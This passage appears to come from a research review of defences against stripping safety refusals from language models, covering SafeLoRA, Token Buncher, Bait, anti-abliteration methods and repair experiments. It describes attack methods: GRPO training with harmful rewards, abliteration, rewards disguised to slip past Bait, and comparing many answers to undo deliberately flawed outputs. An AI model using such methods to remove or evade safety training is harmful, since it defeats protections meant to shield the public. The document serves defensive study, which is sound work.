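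After fine-tuning, SafeLoRA projects the changes to the weights onto a "safe" set of directions and discards the rest. An attacker with a private copy of the model would leave this step out, so SafeLoRA is useful mainly to hosted services. Liu and colleagues rated the harmfulness of answers from 1 to 5. At SafeLoRA's stronger setting, the average fell from 4.81 to 3.12 after SFT and from 4.96 to 3.33 after GRPO. These reductions, 1.69 and 1.63, are almost the same, although Liu and colleagues conclude that SafeLoRA is much less effective against reinforcement learning. Similar reductions are expected because SafeLoRA depends only on the final change to the weights, not on how the attacker produced it.

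Feng and colleagues tested four more defences against four reinforcement learning algorithms, including GRPO and PPO. RepNoise removes information about harmful answers from the model's internal activations. Booster simulates harmful training and weakens its effect. CTRAP and SEAM are meant to make the model break down when someone trains it on harmful data. The table compares them with the team's own defence, Token Buncher. Its figures are averages of the paper's results for three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

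| Defence | Unsafe answers after the attack | GSM8K score before the attack | Harmless requests answered before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 81.1 | 95.3% |
| RepNoise | 61.7% | 63.3 | 46.4% |
| SEAM | 56.6% | 48.1 | 44.4% |
| CTRAP | 55.4% | 59.5 | 80.4% |
| Booster | 52.8% | 62.3 | 72.7% |
| Token Buncher | 0.6% | 80.8 | 92.7% |

The four older defences lowered the share of unsafe answers by about ten percentage points at most, and their protection was gone within 50 training steps. Even before an attack, they made the models worse at math and more likely to refuse harmless requests. The tests used the defences' default settings, and tuning might have helped.

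Feng and colleagues attribute the failure to reinforcement learning being much harder to predict than SFT. SFT pulls the model towards fixed answers along a fairly stable path, which a defender can simulate in advance. In reinforcement learning, the path depends on which answers the model happens to produce.

### Token Buncher and the variety of answers

GRPO provides no training signal when all the answers in a group score the same, and nearly identical answers usually get the same score. Token Buncher therefore trains the model to respond to a harmful request in almost the same way every time, normally with a refusal. The developer applies it before release, so it can protect open-weight models as well as hosted ones.

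The defence measures variety by entropy. If the model gives each possible next token v the probability p(v), the entropy at that point is

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

This is 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely, 0.056 if one of them has a probability of 99%, and 0.001 if one has 99.99%.

Feng and colleagues prove that low entropy limits how strongly any reward can change the model in one step:

‖∇J‖ ≤ C √H̄

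J is the quantity that reinforcement learning tries to increase, H̄ is the model's average entropy on the attacker's requests, and C is a constant. In the proof, the size of the gradient is at most proportional to the square root of 1 − Σ p(y)², where p(y) is the probability of each possible output y. That expression is the probability that two outputs drawn independently will differ, and it can't exceed the entropy:

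1 − Σ p(y)² ≤ 1 − e^(−H) ≤ H

So if two outputs almost always agree, no reward can push the model far.

The guarantee has three weaknesses. The bound scales with the square root of the entropy, so reducing the entropy to a hundredth reduces the bound only to a tenth. The proof also assumes that the model is still close to its starting point, so it covers only the beginning of an attack. Finally, it leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which gives a rare compliant answer a large advantage. Against GRPO, the defence has to make such answers so rare that the attacker seldom samples one.

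The team's first version minimized entropy directly on a set of harmful requests, but it generalized poorly to new ones. After a GRPO attack, Qwen2.5-7B still gave unsafe answers to 42.5% of StrongREJECT's requests, compared with 78.6% without the defence. The final version uses GRPO for the defence itself, rewarding the model for low entropy on 10,000 harmful requests and for staying close to its original behaviour on 800 harmless ones. The team credits the improvement to reinforcement learning's wider exploration, which reaches unusual answers that the first version missed.

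Token Buncher has a second component in case the refusal weakens anyway. Minimizing entropy makes all the alternatives to a refusal improbable but does not change their order, so the beginning of a harmful answer may still be the most likely alternative. Token Buncher therefore also trains the improbable tokens towards random relative probabilities, so that an attack that makes them more likely produces nonsense.

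This second component makes the model less useful to an attacker. After a GRPO attack, the defended Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered only 8.0% of the team's hazardous-knowledge questions, compared with about 65% without the defence. The original model also scored higher than 8.0% before any attack.

The paper's main result is a 52.4% reduction in harmful score, the share of answers that a safety classifier judges unsafe. This is a difference in percentage points, averaged over attacked and unattacked models. For attacked models alone, the share fell by 62 points, as the table shows.

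The team also tested the defence on Qwen2.5-7B against attackers who know about it. More random sampling, larger groups, 500 training steps and a reward for high entropy all left the share of unsafe answers at about 3% or less. Training on requests very different from those the defence had covered raised the share to about 14%, but it fell to 0.5% or less when the team added some of these requests to the defence's training data. An attacker who begins with SFT can bring back harmful answers, but the model then loses general ability, and it loses more if the developer has combined Token Buncher with SEAM.

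The test of larger groups kept the total number of answers per step constant, so it provides little evidence about an attacker who can sample far more answers at each step.

### Bait and the customer's reward

Huang and colleagues published Bait, a defence for hosted services, in November 2026. It is meant to counter an attack in which a customer of a reinforcement learning service trains away the model's refusals by supplying a reward that favours harmful answers. The customer controls the requests and the reward, but the provider samples the answers and updates the weights.

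In some groups, the provider replaces a few of the model's answers with openly harmful ones from another model, without telling the customer which they are. When the rewards come back, the provider calculates

δ = average reward of the inserted answers − average reward of the model's own answers

A reward designed for a legitimate task should not favour the inserted answers. If δ is zero or positive, the provider reverses the sign of every reward in the group before updating the model. The update does not use the inserted answers.

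Suppose a group has eight answers, and the two inserted ones score 0.9 and 1.0. Of the model's own six answers, five are refusals that score 0, and one partly complies and scores 0.4. Then δ = 0.95 − 0.07 = 0.88, so the provider reverses the rewards. Among the model's own answers, this changes the partial answer's advantage from +2.24 to −2.24 and gives each refusal +0.45, so the customer's reward now trains the model to refuse.

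Bait also flags many harmless groups early in training, as many as 75% in one experiment, because a model that cannot yet do the task earns 0 for every answer, which makes δ zero. These false flags usually do no damage, since reversing a group of zeros changes nothing.

To test Bait, Huang and colleagues mixed harmful requests into the training for three ordinary tasks: EZPoints, an arithmetic card game; ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks; and WebShop, which simulates online shopping. About one request in five was harmful. The harmful score is a judge's average rating of the trained model's answers to harmful requests.

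| Task | Harmful score without Bait | Harmful score with Bait | Task accuracy without Bait | Task accuracy with Bait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EZPoints | 28.6 | 6.8 | 91.9 | 95.7 |
| ALFWorld | 59.4 | 14.5 | 50.1 | 49.1 |
| WebShop | 61.1 | 22.0 | 62.0 | 61.1 |
| Average | 49.7 | 14.5 | 68.0 | 68.6 |

On EZPoints, Bait kept the harmful score at its level before training. The results on the other two tasks were less reliable, with spreads of 11.5 and 14.0 points across three runs. These models were also small, with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on EZPoints, the harmful score was 7.0 with Bait and only 11.2 without a defence, so Bait had less to prevent.

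A customer who knows about Bait could try to disguise the reward. When the team tested one such strategy, the share of harmful groups that Bait missed rose from about 5% to about 30%, but the trained model was no more harmful. The disguise also spoiled the reward for the model's own harmful answers. The disguised attack reached a harmful score of 13.7 with one inserted answer per group and 6.2 with six. Other strategies may work better.

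Bait increased training time by 3.8% and memory requirements by 46.7%, and it requires the provider to keep a model that gives harmful answers. It cannot protect open-weight models, because the attacker also controls the sampling and the updates.

### Protecting the refusal direction

Abliteration involves no training run, so a defence that only makes harmful training fail may not affect it. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested this in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* on two defences, SEAM and Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). TAR repeatedly simulates fine-tuning attacks and trains the model to still prefer refusals afterwards.

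SEAM works on gradients. Let g be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and b the gradient of the loss on harmless ones. A training step of size η that makes harmful answers more probable changes the loss on harmless answers by about

−η ⟨g, b⟩

SEAM trains the model so that the gradients of the harmful and harmless losses point in opposing directions. A fine-tuning step that lowers the harmful loss then raises the harmless loss, so harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ordinary abilities. Abliteration edits the weights without gradient steps, so it does not trigger this damage.

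The table gives the ASR for Llama-3.1-8B before and after abliteration.

| Benchmark | No defence | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM hardly helped. TAR seems to have done better, but its figures are uncertain because another table in the same paper gives 68% on AdvBench and 77% on HarmBench for what appears to be the same test. Kuo and colleagues also counted a request as answered if any of 96 edited versions of the model complied, which overstates what one edit can do. With a single edit chosen in advance, the attack success rate against SEAM was 84% on AdvBench, 58% on BeaverTails and only 8% on HarmBench.

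Young summarizes the results of several defences that other researchers designed specifically against abliteration. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025), Abu Shairah and colleagues trained models to give extended refusals, which spread the refusal signal over many tokens. Abliteration lowered these models' refusal rates by at most 10%, compared with 70% to 80% in ordinary models.

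Two groups deleted the refusal direction during safety training so that the model had to learn to refuse without it. Yu and colleagues cut the attack's success on Llama-3-8B from 53% to 10% (*Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, 2025). Yuanbo Xie and colleagues deleted the direction at random and reduced attack success by about 95% (*Beyond Surface Alignment*, 2025).

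In *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026), Muhamed, Diab and Smith added a false signal to the model's activations, so that an attacker who compares harmful and harmless requests finds the wrong direction. The success rate of one attack fell from 88.7% to 18%, but according to *Fool's Gold*, it rose again to 65% when the attacker adapted their estimate of the direction to the defence.

Kuo and colleagues propose a defence that adds simulated abliteration to the training objective and can supplement TAR or SEAM. They report that it lowers the success rate of abliteration by 10% to 20%. *Fool's Gold* notes that 49% to 68% of attempts with variants of abliteration still succeeded.

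All these defences suit open-weight models because developers can apply them before release. Most are designed for attackers who look for a refusal direction. Arbitrary-Rank Ablation does not use one, and Young points out that defences based on estimating the direction may lose their value against such methods. SFT and GRPO do not need the direction either.

### Making the answers unreliable

*Fool's Gold* proposes a defence that assumes attackers will remove the refusals and aims to make the resulting answers untrustworthy. During training, the developer simulates abliteration and teaches the edited model to write fluent answers in which one critical detail is wrong. Other terms in the training objective preserve the released model's refusals and ordinary abilities. Mark Russinovich, who wrote the paper, also led the work on GRP-Obliteration.

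An experiment with a harmless marker phrase showed that a behaviour can stay largely dormant until the attack. Qwen3-14B wrote the phrase in 0.55% of its answers before abliteration and in 99.98% afterwards.

Seven of the eight models in the main tests met the paper's targets. After abliteration, 51% to 90% of their answers to hazardous requests contained a fatal flaw, 27 to 84 percentage points more than for undefended models. The wrong answers show no visible sign of being wrong, so an attacker who doesn't already know the subject has to check every important detail.

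The effect also persisted in case studies of adaptive reinforcement learning attacks, although its strength varied across models and attacks.

An attacker can recover some correct information by comparing many answers to the same request. Comparing 64 answers per request produced a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the requests tested on Qwen3-14B, and for considerably more on some other models. The defence also fails if the developer has already published an unprotected version of the model, so it can protect only new releases.

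### Repairing an unaligned model

Liu and colleagues tried to undo their own attack by reversing its reward. They used GRPO with the same 64 harmful prompts but gave refusals the highest score. This worked well on DeepSeek's distilled Llama model, which had no dedicated safety training. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 29.05% to 0.36%, though conversation quality also fell, from 7.22 to 6.39 out of 10.

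The same training failed on the Llama-3-8B model whose alignment had been removed. The attack success rate barely moved, from 96.86% to 96.48%, while conversation quality fell from 7.73 to 2.73 and average accuracy from 80.9% to 52.9%.

Liu and colleagues see a basic asymmetry in this result, because they think safety training imposes only surface-level constraints that reversing the reward cannot restore after an attack. But GRPO learns only when the answers in a group score differently, which may be enough to explain the failure. The unaligned model complied almost every time, so its groups rarely contained a refusal to reinforce. The DeepSeek model fully complied with less than a third of requests, so it had many better answers to learn from. The collapse in quality shows that the training did change the unaligned model, perhaps by rewarding broken answers that the judge rated as less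 harmful.

SFT avoids this difficulty because it supplies the refusals, and Zhang and colleagues restored refusals this way with one safe example. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) used SFT in November to repair an abliterated copy of Google's Gemma 4 12B. They gave the task to an AI agent, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Over 12 hours, it wrote example conversations, trained the model on them, tested the result and started again from the abliterated copy with improved data. It ultimately selected a version trained on 1,098 conversations.

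Skye and Eam then tested this version on 337 questions that the agent had not used during development. Another OpenAI model graded each response three times.

| Judgment | Official model | Abliterated copy | Repaired copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful help given | 26 of 663 (3.9%) | 470 of 663 (70.9%) | 1 of 663 (0.2%) |
| Harmless request refused | 8 of 348 (2.3%) | 0 of 348 (0%) | 25 of 348 (7.2%) |

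The repaired copy gave harmful help even less often than the official model, but it refused harmless requests about three times as often. That increase exceeded the five-point limit Skye and Eam had set. The final test questions came from the same two benchmarks as the development questions, so it is unclear how well the repair would work on different requests.

The two experiments used different attacks and different repair methods, so they do not show that abliteration is easier to undo than GRPO. Repairing a GRPO-attacked model with SFT would help separate the effect of the attack from that of the repair method. Repair helps only people who want a safe model, and it cannot change the copies that others keep.

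### Testing after fine-tuning, and the one-prompt case

The safety tests that Microsoft recommends after fine-tuning work against every method, because they do not depend on how the model lost its refusals. They can catch accidental damage as well as a deliberate attack, and a provider can then decline to serve the model. They offer no protection when someone unaligns an open-weight model on purpose.

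It is unclear how well the other defences would hold against training on one prompt. Liu and colleagues tested T-Vaccine against 64 harmful prompts, and Feng and colleagues used 4,000 in their main tests of Token Buncher. Huang and colleagues write that Bait also applies to Microsoft's one-prompt attack. This is plausible because Bait examines each group of answers separately, but their main experiments used many prompts. *Fool's Gold* includes tests with reinforcement learning but does not try to prevent the loss of refusals.

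Training on a single prompt could be a particular problem for Token Buncher. The attacker needs only one request on which the model's answers still vary, and its weaker results on unfamiliar requests suggest that such requests can remain after the defence is applied.
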